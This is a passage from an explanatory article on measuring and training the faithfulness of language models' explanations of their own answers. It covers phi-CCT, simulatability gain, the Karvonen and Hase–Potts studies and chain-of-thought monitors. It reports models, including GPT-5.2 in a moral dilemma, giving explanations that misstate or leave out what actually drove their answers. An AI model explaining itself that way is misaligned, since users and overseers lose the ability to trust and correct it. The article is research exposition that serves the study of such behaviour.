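|---|---|---|
| The answer changed | 30 | 20 |
| The answer did not change | 10 | 40 |

A score based only on the first row would be 60%, and a model could raise it to 100% by mentioning every insertion. The phi-CCT measure that Cheah and colleagues use is the correlation between influence and mention, which here is

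(30 × 40 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 50 × 50) = 0.41

A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores zero.

Even a perfect score would cover only the influences that the researchers planted. An explanation that correctly mentions "secretly" could still leave out a stereotype about people called Jordan. The software can also miscount mentions because it looks for forms of the inserted word. It would miss "without telling anyone", and it would presumably count "the word 'secretly' made no difference" as a mention. The tests may also become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that planted hints change newer models' answers less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to examine.

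### Predicting the model's next answer

That paper's own test relies on prediction instead. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a similar question. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar question, and then predicts again after reading the first model's explanation. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

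If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of a possible 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also compares predictions with and without the explanation, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) makes the same comparison with both human users and model judges.

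*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For most of them, the researchers paired real records that differed in one or two features, which avoided the unnatural text that deletions can create. Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models. Across subjects, it ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

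Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so the model's explanations left out much useful information.

Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The share was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

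The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so the other model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of it. The original explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the paper concludes that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why a model might give that answer, which another model can also write, and self-knowledge appears to add only a little.

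Prediction can also test tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches real conversations for odd behaviour and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

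The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They then let it use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to hide a particular behaviour, so the result may depend on how ordinary and varied the causes are.

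### Whether these tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit explanations that language models write about themselves. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so when its answer changes after the input is edited, the edit may not be the cause. Even removing a comma can change an answer, though no reader would consider the input different. When researchers remove the evidence, a model may still answer using information learned in training, or it may refuse because the edited text is unusual. Test texts written by another model may also contain patterns that the tested model can exploit.

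The first two problems are serious for a test that runs each input once, but researchers can measure and reduce them. Suppose the model answers no to the doctor in 27 of 30 runs with the full trial report, and in 12 of 30 runs without the sentence about mortality. Random variation is very unlikely to cause a fall from 90% to 40%. As a control, researchers can delete the sentence about nausea instead. If that also reduces the count to about 12, the model is reacting to any deletion, and the test provides little evidence about the mortality finding. Karvonen and colleagues follow the first part of this approach. They sample 30 responses for each original prompt and compare rates of behaviour.

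A model that keeps its answer after the evidence is removed is less of a problem for the tests than the argument suggests. If an explanation attributes the answer to a sentence the model did not need, the test has found a likely fault, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such behaviour can be evidence of unfaithfulness. The result does not justify concluding that the sentence had no influence at all. Their objection to unnatural text is a strong one against word deletion, but much weaker against a comparison of two realistic patient records.

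Herrewijnen and colleagues mention prediction tests only in a footnote, where they set the tests aside as rooted in both plausibility and faithfulness. They also report no experiments. Their paper therefore gives good reasons to distrust a single deletion score, but it does not address the evidence that explanations help observers predict a model's real behaviour.

That evidence is limited mainly to questions with two possible answers about people described by a few features, and the researchers say that extending the method to free text is an open problem. A doctor also can't tell from an average gain of 30% whether a particular explanation is misleading.

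An explanation can predict a model's behavior well and still give the wrong cause. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". If the rule is accurate, a user can predict every refusal. But the model might be responding to talk of violence, if the two always appeared together in the prompts tested. The rule would then wrongly predict a refusal when someone asked about a bath bomb. The choice of test questions therefore matters as much as the scoring formula, and the most informative questions are those for which the stated cause and other likely causes predict different behavior.

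### Training models to mention what influenced them

Researchers can use any of these tests as a training reward. Cheah and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for mentioning an inserted word or hint only when it had changed the answer. The gains that carried over to new datasets barely carried over to a different kind of insertion. Llama trained on random words had a phi-CCT of only 0.178 on hints about what a user or teacher believed, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. Training Llama on hints did not improve its results on random words.

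The team also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this but still failed to mention the insertion's influence when they explained an answer, so recognising an influence and disclosing it appear to need separate training.

Two details make the gains from the reward hard to interpret. The researchers labelled the influential insertions before training and did not update the labels, although training may have changed the models' answers. Some of the higher score may come from answers changing to match the old labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of a false mention but may remove context that a reader would want.

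Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained much larger models and rewarded reasoning that let another model predict their answers. In one setting, they added cues such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The model could defer to the professor without penalty, but the reward encouraged it to admit when it had done so and not to claim an influence that was absent. When the written reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it to state the influence, and the new version became a training example.

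To measure the result, Hase and Potts used a monitor, a model that reads the reasoning and judges whether the cue affected the answer. Their score is

√(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised this score by about 35 points. With varied follow-up questions in place of the cues, the accuracy of predictions rose by only about 2 points. A planted cue gives the model one obvious thing to mention, while an ordinary answer may depend on many things that no one has identified. The improvement also did not carry over from cues that favour an answer to cues against one. The models apparently learned something narrower than a general habit of reporting their reasons.

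Karvonen and colleagues achieved wider transfer by training on the varied causes of behaviour their system had found in real conversations. They showed a model its own response and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. The trained models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which were not used in training.

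The researchers acknowledge that this skill has limited practical value, because anyone who suspects a cause, such as the names "max" and "min", can make the edit and run the model. Someone with no idea why the model misread the program needs an explanation that identifies the cause without a hint. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations, the results were weaker and mixed.
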